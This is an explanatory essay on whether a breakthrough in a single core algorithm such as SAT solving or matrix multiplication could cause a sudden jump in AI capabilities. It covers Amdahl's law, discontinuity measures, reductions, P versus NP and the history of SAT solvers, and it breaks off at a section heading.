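# Breakthroughs in one core algorithm as a source of sudden AI capability jumps

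## What counts as a core subroutine and as a jump

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a class of problems, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two towns. Large programs call a few basic procedures over and over, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or searching through a set of options. A core subroutine is a basic procedure that many programs call. One example is solving satisfiability (SAT) problems, which means determining whether some setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true. Engineers translate questions about chip designs and timetables into such formulas so that a general solver can answer them. Matrix multiplication is another example, and AI depends on it heavily. According to *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating how language models run on graphics chips, dense matrix multiplications dominate the layers of these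 models.

If so much software relies on so few procedures, a large improvement in one of them might raise the abilities of AI systems suddenly and broadly. That would take four steps. First, someone has to find a better algorithm. Second, the algorithm has to be faster on inputs of the sizes people really have, which a proof about ever-larger inputs does not guarantee. Third, the procedure has to account for enough of a program's running time that the whole program speeds up. Fourth, the saved computation has to lead to greater ability, such as a better model for the same money or success at a task that was previously infeasible. Most of a speedup can be lost at any of these steps, so a dramatic algorithmic result is weak evidence of a dramatic jump in AI abilities.

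### Faster on paper and faster in use

Computer scientists describe an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the input size, n. The textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. The power of n, here 3, is the running-time exponent. This description leaves out the constant factor, the fixed number that multiplies the power of n. Algorithms that take 5·n² and 5,000·n² steps both count as n² algorithms, though the second is a thousand times slower at every size.

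The constant factor matters when a new algorithm raises it while lowering the exponent. Suppose the old method takes n³ steps and the new one takes 1,000·n². The new method is faster only above n = 1,000, which is called the crossover size. At n = 100 it takes ten million steps to the old method's one million, so it is ten times slower, while at n = 10,000 it is ten times faster. Someone whose inputs never exceed a few hundred entries gains nothing from it. Some celebrated algorithms have a crossover size larger than any input that will ever exist, and computer scientists call these galactic algorithms.

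A very small change in the exponent can be just as useless in practice. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, from 2 to 1.9992. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm. The result was a major event in theory, because a whole branch of the field had worked from the hypothesis that no such improvement exists. But the speedup is only n^0.0008, which is about 1.011 for a list of a million numbers. Even if the new algorithm had no larger constant factor than the old, it would save about one percent of the work. It would need a list of roughly 10³⁷⁶ numbers to run twice as fast.

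These are extreme cases. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 algorithm families using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They could reconstruct the constant factors for 65% of the families, and on average these had hardly grown between the first algorithm and the last. Fast matrix multiplication is an important exception, and they knew of no implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, because the constants are so large. They also concede that complicated algorithms may have worse constants and be more likely to have constants that nobody has worked out, so the average probably understates the growth a little.

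How much faster a new algorithm is depends on the size of the input, even where constant factors don't distort the comparison, so any figure for the speedup has to specify a size. For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item closest to a given one, Sherry and Thompson put the total improvement at 15-fold for a hundred items and about four million-fold for a hundred million. The median algorithm family in their study improved by 6% a year at n = 1,000 and by 28% a year at n = one billion.

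The same history shows that the first step of the chain does move in jumps. Hardware improved smoothly over the decades, while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, averaging 1.44 per family after the initial algorithm. Almost half of the families saw little or no improvement, and many of those never will. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites earlier work on lower bounds, which found that about half of the problems studied already have algorithms with the best possible growth rate. Further gains on those problems can come only from reducing the constant factor or accepting an approximate answer.

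Growth rates usually describe the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, and typical inputs can be far easier. Trying every setting of 100 variables in a SAT formula takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, which no computer could finish. Solvers still settle many formulas with far more variables, because formulas from practice have structure that a solver can exploit. So a theorem may improve the worst case without changing typical running times, and an engineering trick may cut typical running times a thousandfold without improving the proven worst case. Sherry and Thompson counted only worst-case improvements, so their history omits such tricks.

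Step counts also don't account for hardware. *KernelSight-LM* explains that a graphics chip's speed may be limited by arithmetic or by memory traffic. When memory traffic is the limit, an algorithm that reduces only arithmetic saves no time.

### From one procedure to the whole program

Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the gain for a whole program when one part of it gets faster:

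speedup of the program = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the part's share of the original running time, and s is how many times faster the part now runs. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives the law as a special case of a weighted average, in which each part of a program is weighted by its share of the original running time. If a part takes half the time and becomes ten times faster, the program runs about 1.8 times as fast. No improvement to that part alone can make the program more than twice as fast.

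Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose algorithms and automatic tests score them. The system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in Google's Gemini models, which made that piece of code run 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Under Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the code had taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%. A theorem that sped up matrix multiplication in general would affect much more of the work than one piece of tuned code does, so it matters how broadly one defines "one procedure".

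Engineers usually have to improve the surrounding routines to get the full benefit of a faster one. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) describes a faster routine for inverting triangular matrices inside one layer of the Qwen language models. Using this routine alone made the layer of a small model up to 1.29 times as fast. When the researchers also optimized the layer's five other routines and merged them all into one, the figure rose to 2.18.

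Turning saved computation into ability is the least mechanical step. A developer can use less computation overall, or use the savings for a larger model or more search per question. The resulting gain in ability depends on how performance responds to computation. Researchers sometimes convert an improvement in performance back into computation by reporting a new method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which computation would have had to increase to produce the same improvement.

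### A jump, measured in years

Whether an improvement counts as sudden depends on how fast things were improving already. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, therefore defines a discontinuity as a single advance worth many years of earlier progress on some measure. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

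Many measures in computing grow by a constant factor each year instead of a constant amount. For these the question is how many years of growth by the usual yearly factor g would multiply up to the gain k. Setting gᵗ = k and solving for t gives

years = ln k / ln g

where k is the factor by which the advance exceeds what the trend would have delivered by that date. (If k is the gain over the last record, one subtracts the years since that record.) Take a tenfold gain in a field where progress is threefold a year. Then ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

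AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals ten to a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals a hundred years or more. In a field that improves threefold a year, one advance would have to bring a gain of about 59,000-fold to reach the ten-year mark, compared with 1.8-fold in a field that improves 6% a year. The thresholds are therefore very demanding for fast-moving fields. In AI, an advance worth two years of progress could matter a great deal and still fall well short of them.

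Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fit the earlier ships better. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only if, in a researcher's judgment, it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

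### The choice of measure

The same advance can be a jump on one measure and a small change on another. Suppose a core subroutine becomes ten times faster at the problem sizes people use. The table applies the formula to three measures of this advance. For the subroutine itself, it uses the 6% yearly improvement that Sherry and Thompson found for the median algorithm family at n = 1,000. For the whole program, it assumes threefold progress a year from all sources together.

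| Measure | Gain (k) | Usual yearly factor (g) | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the procedure | 10 | 1.06 | about 40 |
| Speed of a program that spent half its time on the procedure | 1.8 | 3 | about 0.5 |
| Speed of a program that spent a twentieth of its time on it | 1.05 | 3 | about 0.04 (two weeks) |

The jump in a single day equals four decades of progress in the procedure, but between two weeks and half a year of progress in the program.

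The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of trend in the speed of sending a short message, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and Grace calculates that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive but, on weak evidence, were no clear advance in cost-effectiveness. Across her cases, Grace found more discontinuities in single features of a product than in overall performance, and the speed of one subroutine looks much more like a single feature.

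Thresholds can turn gradual progress into a jump. Airplanes improved year by year after 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew the whole distance about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Similarly, a computation that gets steadily more efficient could pass the point at which some use of it first becomes practical.

A capability jump here means a discontinuity in AI's ability across many tasks. Success at a single new task is poor evidence of one, since the first success at anything is an infinite gain over zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately, and argues that if a new ability were important, some broader measure that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also jump.

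Broad measures of AI ability can disagree too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the model represented about six months of progress in two, which would put it four months ahead of trend. On a similar index from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, outside estimates put it on trend. A commenter pointed out that both figures rest on the same Anthropic data, and that the outside estimate only converts them to a scale that includes other companies' models. Much of the difference may therefore come from whether Mythos is compared with Anthropic's earlier models or with the whole field.

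### Jumps and faster growth

Progress can also be very fast without a jump. For example, a single discovery might multiply a measure by ten overnight, with growth before and after it staying at threefold a year. If growth instead rose from threefold to ninefold a year, without the overnight jump, the measure would reach the same level as in the first case after 2.1 years and be higher from then on. AI Impacts makes the same distinction about AI systems that speed up AI research. Such a feedback loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step is only a little faster than the last, though from the outside it could feel much like one.

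Grace counted fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation, but it suggests that a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

Telling a jump from a steady acceleration requires a fixed baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes spotting unusual AI progress by quantifying progress, determining the baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. If the baseline moves up with every release, a steady acceleration never counts as a break. AI Impacts' method partly has this problem, because it starts a new, faster trend after two surprising points in a row.

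Recent AI data show both a jump and a faster trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted curves to four measures. On three of them, the curve that best predicted unseen data had separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and for all other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and the three that did were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The change is also hard to attribute to any one procedure, because over the same few months developers began to use more computation for each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning,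 which trains a model by rewarding good results.

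## How one faster algorithm speeds up many problems

A faster algorithm for one problem also speeds up every other problem that people know how to translate into it. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. It quickly turns any input for problem A into an input for problem B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B also solves A quickly. The best argument that a single algorithm could raise AI abilities in every area relies on reductions to SAT, because a huge range of problems can be translated into it.

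### Translating a timetable into a formula

Graph coloring is the problem of giving each point in a network one of a few colors so that no two linked points share a color. Exam scheduling is the same problem, with exams as the points, time slots as the colors, and a link between any two exams that the same student has to take. Suppose there are three slots and four exams, A, B, C and D, and every pair is linked except A and D.

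To translate this into SAT, introduce a true-or-false variable for each exam and slot. A1 is true if exam A takes place in slot 1, and so on, which makes 12 variables. Then write the rules as clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one has to hold:

- Every exam needs a slot. For exam A, the clause is "A1 or A2 or A3". There are four such clauses.
- Clashing exams can't share a slot. For A and B in slot 1, the clause is "not A1 or not B1". Five clashing pairs and three slots make 15 such clauses.

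A SAT solver looks for a setting of the variables that makes all 19 clauses true. One such setting has B1, C2, A3 and D3 true and everything else false, which puts B in the first slot, C in the second, and A and D together in the third. If a student signs up for both A and D, the formula needs three more clauses and no setting works, because four exams that all clash need four slots. The formula doesn't need clauses limiting each exam to one slot, because if a setting gives an exam two, the scheduler can pick either.

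With n exams and m clashes, the formula has 3n variables and n + 3m clauses, and a computer can write it out almost instantly. Whoever writes the translation doesn't need to know how to solve timetables. This translation lets a fast SAT algorithm solve timetables, but using a fast timetable algorithm to solve SAT would require another translation, from SAT into timetables.

### Why so many problems translate into SAT

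In this theory, an algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that have an efficient algorithm. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not any efficient algorithm can find one.

*The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives the example of students who need partners for a project. There are more than 300 billion trillion ways to pair up 40 students, but in 1965 Jack Edmonds published an efficient method for finding compatible pairs. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding compatible groups of three, although a proposed grouping is quick to check.

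In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT, a result now called the Cook–Levin theorem. Every problem in NP has a program that checks a proposed solution in a bounded number of steps. The proof translates a run of that program into a formula, with one variable for each bit of the computer's memory at each step. A single step changes only a little of the memory, by fixed rules, so short clauses can require each state of the memory to follow correctly from the one before. More clauses fix the input and require the program to end by accepting. The formula leaves the bits of the proposed solution open for the solver to fill in. Any setting of the variables that satisfies the formula is then a full record of the program accepting a solution, and the solution can be read off from it.

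A program can use at most about T bits of memory in T steps, so the simplest version of this formula has about T² variables. That number can be large, but it is still a fixed power of the original input size. An efficient SAT algorithm would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently, and P would equal NP.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it, so an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. SAT was the first known example, and coloring a graph with three colors is another. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands.

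### The case for a general jump

If someone found a SAT algorithm that took about n² steps with a small constant factor, that one algorithm would provide several abilities that now require separate methods.

One of these problems is finding proofs. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) asked how many steps a machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. A machine that tried every string of 100 symbols from a 50-symbol alphabet would have about 10¹⁷⁰ strings to check. If the number of steps grew only like n or n², Gödel wrote, machines could take over all of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms." Mathematicians would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question. He considered such slow growth entirely possible.

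Planning works in much the same way. The question is whether some sequence of at most T actions leads from the present situation to a goal. A translation into SAT has variables for the actions and the state of the world at each step, and clauses that describe what each action does.

For AI, the most important case is learning. Given a set of inputs and their correct outputs, is there a circuit of at most s logic gates that matches all of them? This question is in NP because running a proposed circuit on the examples is quick. Repeating it for different values of s finds the smallest circuit that fits the data. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) described how this could train a computer to do any task that humans can do, using only examples from a human expert. The computer could learn to recognize grammatical English without anyone programming in the grammar.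 With a feasible algorithm for an NP-complete problem, Impagliazzo wrote, computers would have the abilities "currently depicted in science fiction." Fortnow likewise expected near-perfect vision and translation to become trivial.

This would clearly be a capability jump. It would also break the codes that protect online payments and messages, because finding a secret key is an NP problem too. In a comment on the 2026 post, Gasarch doubts that civilization would get through that transition in good shape.

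### Polynomial is not the same as practical

The argument above assumed n² steps and a small constant factor, but P = NP guarantees neither. The table gives the running time for different exponents, assuming a constant factor of one and a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| Steps | 1,000 variables | 1,000,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.001 seconds | 17 minutes |
| n³ | 1 second | 32 years |
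| n⁴ | 17 minutes | 32 million years |
| n¹⁰ | 32 trillion years | about 3 × 10⁴³ years |

Formulas with a million variables are not unusual, and Fortnow noted in 2009 that solvers in competitions could often settle them. An algorithm that took n¹⁰ steps on a formula with n variables would win the million-dollar prize for settling P versus NP but be useless on formulas that large. Impagliazzo set aside whether an n¹⁰⁰ algorithm would be feasible. Such an algorithm would be slower than trying all 2ⁿ settings until the formula had about 1,000 variables, at which point both methods would take about 10³⁰⁰ steps.

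Some of the benefits also require running the algorithm within itself, which raises the exponent in the running time. Impagliazzo's example is designing the smallest chip that computes a given function for every possible input. Testing a proposed chip means searching for an input on which it gives the wrong output, a hard problem that a fast SAT algorithm would solve. Finding the smallest chip then becomes an NP problem whose checking program includes a run of the SAT algorithm. If SAT takes n² steps, the checking takes about n² steps and the formula for the whole design has at least that many variables, so solving it takes at least n⁴ steps.

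On the other hand, a large jump might not need P = NP at all, since what matters in practice is how hard typical inputs are. Impagliazzo described five worlds that were all consistent with what was known:

- **Algorithmica:** P = NP, or something just as good holds.
- **Heuristica:** some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but they are all easy on average.
- **Pessiland:** it is easy to produce hard problems, but not hard problems together with their solutions, so they are useless for making codes.
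- **Minicrypt:** there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is enough for some cryptography but not for public-key codes, where strangers can communicate securely without first sharing a secret.
- **Cryptomania:** public-key codes are possible.

Heuristica would look almost like Algorithmica to most users, but Impagliazzo points out that the time to solve a problem in Heuristica may depend on how long it took to think the problem up. If solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem, the total time spent triples with every round, so a long chain of research soon becomes infeasible. The smallest chips might also be exactly the rare cases on which the algorithm fails.

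### What fast search would not supply

Even a perfect SAT algorithm would need data. A standard result in learning theory is that if a program that takes b bits to write down fits m randomly chosen examples, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new cases is at most about (0.69b + 4.6)/m. For a program of a million bits, it takes about 69 million examples to guarantee an error rate below 1% with that confidence, however quickly the computer found the program. A program that fits an expert's decisions also copies the expert's mistakes.

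A faster algorithm would also need a goal that a computer can check. Impagliazzo's perfect chip layouts depend on someone first defining "optimal", just as Gödel's machine depends on someone choosing the axioms. A computer can check a proof or the length of a delivery route, but it can't check whether a drug is safe in people without a model of the human body accurate enough to replace the trial.

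The size of the jump also depends on what AI can do without the algorithm. It would be smaller in 2026 than in 1995, because much of what people expected from P = NP has arrived by other means. In 1995, Impagliazzo dismissed neural networks as relying on a much stronger assumption about which tasks they could perform, yet language models learned English grammar from examples. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), by Fortnow and Gasarch, recalls an old joke that whoever proved P = NP could use it to collect the other six Millennium Prizes. AI has since produced a formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those prizes, without any such algorithm. Fortnow and Gasarch ask what, apart from breaking codes, people could do with P = NP that they can't already do without it. That probably understates the gain, since a guaranteed optimum is better than a good guess.

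### Whether such an algorithm exists

P versus NP is still open. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would rule out an efficient algorithm for SAT. Fortnow writes on his blog with Gasarch that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", though he would be happy to be wrong. A commenter objects that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, and that people have solved many problems that once seemed hopeless.

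In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checked proof of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. The determinant multiplies entries together, one from each row and column, and adds up all such products, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. The permanent adds up the same products with plus signs only. The determinant is easy to compute, but the theorem shows that no efficient method can compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that an n-by-n table requires at least 2 to the power c·(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some positive constant c. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method.

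The theorem doesn't rule out a fast SAT algorithm, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives an example of how the two settings differ. Deciding whether a simple logical formula can ever be true is NP-complete, but a fast randomized algorithm solves the matching problem of whether a calculation using only addition and multiplication can ever give a nonzero result.

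Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts numbers on how little the year's results changed his mind. His confidence that P ≠ NP went from 97% to 95% when a surprisingly fast 3-SAT algorithm appeared in October, and back up to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. (3-SAT is SAT with at most three alternatives per clause.)

### How translation can use up a smaller gain

A SAT algorithm that is faster than today's but still not polynomial-time is more plausible than a polynomial-time one. Whether it speeds up other problems depends on how much larger they become when translated into SAT.

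The exam formula has 3n variables for n exams, so it grows in proportion to the number of exams. The obvious formula for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities, grows faster. It has a variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour. That makes n² variables, or 1,600 for 40 cities, before adding any to track distances.

A SAT algorithm that took 2^√N steps for N variables would be far faster than one that took 2^N. Scheduling 1,200 exams gives a formula with 3,600 variables, so the algorithm would take 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁸, while trying every timetable would take about 10⁵⁷². For the traveling salesman problem with n cities, the formula has at least n² variables, so the algorithm would take at least 2ⁿ steps. The best direct algorithm already takes roughly 2ⁿ, so solving the problem through SAT would bring no real speedup.

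The real 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026 improves on exponential time by much less than this. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. The best algorithms for these still take roughly 2ⁿ and 2^(n/2) steps, because the translations into 3-SAT have too many variables. To speed up all NP problems in this way, a 3-SAT algorithm would need a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of n, including √n and the tenth root of n. The exponent would then still grow that slowly even if a translation squared or cubed the number of variables.

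A polynomial algorithm would still be polynomial after any of these translations, but with a higher exponent. If solving SAT with N variables took N² steps, and a problem of size n needed n² variables when translated into SAT, solving that problem would take n⁴ steps.

### One matrix algorithm and the problems it sped up

The 3SUM result of October 2026 is the clearest recent case of a gain spreading through reductions. The paper, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, also lowers the exponent for all-pairs shortest paths (finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network) from 3 to 2.9995. Both improvements come from one algorithm for multiplying thin matrices.

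The new algorithm multiplies a matrix with N rows and D columns by one with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The full product has N² entries, but the algorithm computes only a chosen set of at most N²/√D. Computing these entries separately would take about N²·√D steps, and computing the whole product would take slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063. Like other fast methods, it repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones, but it skips every branch that contributes to none of the chosen entries. Few branches remain because the chosen entries share so many of them.

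This relates to shortest paths because multiplying matrices can help find triangles in a network. In a network with left, middle and right points, one matrix can record which middle points each left point is linked to, and another can do the same for the right points. Each entry of their product counts the middle points that a left point and a right point share. If those two points are also linked, each shared middle point completes a triangle. Earlier researchers had shown that 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths both reduce to Exact Triangle, the problem of finding a triangle whose three link weights add up to zero. They had also shown that Exact Triangle reduces to looking for triangles in networks like this one.

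Each reduction loses part of the saving. The exponent for Exact Triangle falls by 0.0017, from 3 to 2.9983. The reduction from 3SUM preserves half of that saving and the reduction from shortest paths preserves a third, giving exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. Researchers designed these reductions to show that problems were hard, which didn't depend on how much of a saving they preserved. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect better reductions to improve the exponents.

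At the same time, many other problems became faster to solve in theory, including finding the second-shortest route between two points, packing the most valuable items into a limited space, and computing tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare the structures of RNA molecules. But no faster algorithm follows for a problem if the known reductions only lead to it, not from it. For example, 3SUM reduces to deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line. A fast algorithm for the points problem would therefore also solve 3SUM quickly, but the reduction doesn't work in reverse, so a fast algorithm for 3SUM doesn't help with the points. No faster algorithm for SAT follows either, since SAT has no known reduction to these problems.

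In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) count around 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM and about as many equivalent to all-pairs shortest paths. They note that no counterpart to the Cook–Levin theorem connects either problem to an entire class like NP.

For 3SUM, the gain stays tiny even on lists far longer than a million numbers. With equal constant factors, the speedup on a billion numbers would be

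(10⁹)^(2 − 1.9992) = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

or less than 2%. At a billion steps a second, the old method would take about 32 years and the new one about six months less. For shortest paths in a network of a billion points, the speedup would be about 1%. A randomized version of the 3SUM algorithm has an exponent of 1.998, which would make it about 4% faster than the old method. In reality the constant factors are "enormous", as Alman and Vassilevska Williams put it, so none of these gains is available at that size.

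A bigger improvement to 3SUM could speed up other problems through the same reductions. Fortnow and Gasarch suggest replacing the old conjecture about 3SUM with a new one, that no algorithm can solve it in fewer than about n^1.5 steps. An algorithm that reached that limit with the same constant factor as the old method would be about 32,000 times as fast on a billion numbers.

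## Satisfiability: practical solvers and the 2026 theoretical breakthrough

SAT has had two independent breakthroughs, one practical and one theoretical. Between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, solvers became hundreds or thousands of times faster on many formulas from industry, without anyone proving a better worst-case running time. In October 2026, AI models found an algorithm with a far better proven running time, but the proofs guarantee no speedup on any formula small enough for a computer to store.

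### How a modern solver searches

Take a formula with seven variables and six clauses:

1. not A or B
2. not C or D
3. not P or Q
4. P or Q
5. not B or not Q or R
6. not Q or not R

The solver begins by guessing that A is true, a step known as branching. Clause 1 can now hold only if B is true, so the solver sets B to true without guessing. Filling in forced values is called unit propagation, and it takes up most of a solver's running time. The solver then guesses that C is true, which forces D, and guesses that P is true, which forces Q through clause 3. With B and Q both true, clause 5 forces R to be true, which violates clause 6.

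The solver now does conflict analysis, working backwards from the broken clause. Clause 6 failed because Q and R were both true, and R was true only because B and Q were. So B and Q can never both be true. The solver adds "not B or not Q" to the formula as a learned clause. This follows from the original six clauses, so adding it rules out no solutions.

B got its value from the first guess, and C and D had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver therefore undoes its guesses about P and C together and returns to the point just after the first guess, a step called backjumping. B is still true at that point, so the learned clause makes Q false. Clause 3 then makes P false, which violates clause 4. This time the solver finds that clauses 3 and 4 together require Q to be true whatever P is, so it learns the clause "Q" and drops its guess about A as well. With Q true, clause 6 makes R false,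 the first learned clause makes B false, and clause 1 makes A false. Setting C and D to true completes a solution, and P can take either value.

That took two conflicts. A solver that only branched and propagated would go back to its latest guess after each conflict. It would fail with P true and with P false, repeat both failures after changing C, and only then change A. If the formula had twenty unrelated pairs like C and D, and the solver guessed all of them before P, it would fail about two million times (2 × 2²⁰), whereas a solver with learned clauses would still fail only twice.

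Solvers also restart often, dropping all their current guesses but keeping the learned clauses. Without restarts, a bad early guess can trap the search for hours.

### From DPLL to Chaff

Branching and unit propagation come from the DPLL procedure. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam began it in 1960, and Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland gave it its lasting form in 1962. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published GRASP, the solver that combined branching with conflict analysis, learned clauses and backjumping. Solvers began using restarts in the late 1990s, after researchers noticed that a solver could take seconds or days on the same formula depending on its random choices.

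Chaff, which Matthew Moskewicz and colleagues presented in 2001, kept GRASP's method but made it much faster. A clause with fifty alternatives can't force a variable's value until forty-nine are false, so Chaff watched just two alternatives in each clause and ignored the clause until one of them became false. It also had a new rule for choosing the next guess. Each variable had a score that rose when the variable appeared in a learned clause and faded with time, so the search concentrated on variables involved in recent conflicts. Both ideas are engineering advances, and neither improves the worst-case guarantee. Moskewicz and colleagues reported that Chaff was ten to a hundred times as fast as earlier solvers on difficult benchmarks.

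### How large a jump Chaff was

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected figures from Marques-Silva, who ran solvers from different years on the same formulas. These are some of the times in seconds, with a limit of 1,800:

| Formula | POSIT (1994) | GRASP (1996) | Chaff (2003 version) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136 | 13.57 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| bf1355-638 | 310.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
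| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.55 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17.47 | 44.95 |
| fifo8_300 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 348.5 | 39.31 |
| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 71.89 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

Chaff was about a hundred times as fast as GRASP on design_1 and more than a hundred times as fast on 4pipe_4_ooo, which comes from checking a processor design. It was no faster on bf1355-638, where GRASP had already cut the time more than 15,000-fold. None of the solvers finished c6288, which comes from a circuit that multiplies numbers. Another processor formula in Grace's collection, 2dlx__bug005, took over 3,000 seconds in 1998 and 2.9 seconds in 2001.

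Whether a hundredfold gain is a discontinuity depends on the rate of progress it is compared with. Grace also looked at the SAT Competitions, in which solvers run on the same formulas, and compared the best times from 2007 to 2011 on 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in consecutive contests. The average formula took 19% less time each year, so solvers became about 1.23 times as fast annually. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about 22 years. GRASP and Chaff were five years apart, so the gain came about 17 years early, enough for what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity.

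But Chaff should be compared with the progress before it, which was much faster. After two years, GRASP was at least 52 times as fast as POSIT on design_1, a gain of more than sevenfold a year. At that pace a hundredfold gain takes less than two and a half years, and Chaff came five years after GRASP. Two solvers are weak evidence of a trend, though, and Marques-Silva chose the formulas to illustrate fast progress. Grace also couldn't identify the hardware. The safest reading is that learned clauses and Chaff's engineering together produced a jump on formulas from chip design between about 1996 and 2001, and that GRASP's share was at least as large as Chaff's.

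The time limit makes the jump look sharper. Grace notes that solvers in these data tend to go straight from running out of time on a formula to solving it fairly quickly. A tenfold speedup could look like a new ability to an engineer whose formula had taken longer than the limit.

Progress after Chaff varied by formula. From one competition to the next, solvers became almost instantaneous on some formulas, hardly changed on others, and took two to ten times as long on a few. They improved by 24% a year on formulas that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% on those that had taken less than a second. Grace's way of averaging gives too much weight to formulas that an earlier solver happened to finish unusually quickly, so it somewhat understates progress.

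Hardware also improved over the same decades. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared its contribution to faster solving with that of algorithms in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), by running twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

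Language models have since begun to improve solvers too. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Cunxi Yu and colleagues had language-model agents rewrite solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and test each version. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. The agents started from mature solvers, so they extended two decades of tuning rather than replacing the method.

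### What engineers did with faster solvers

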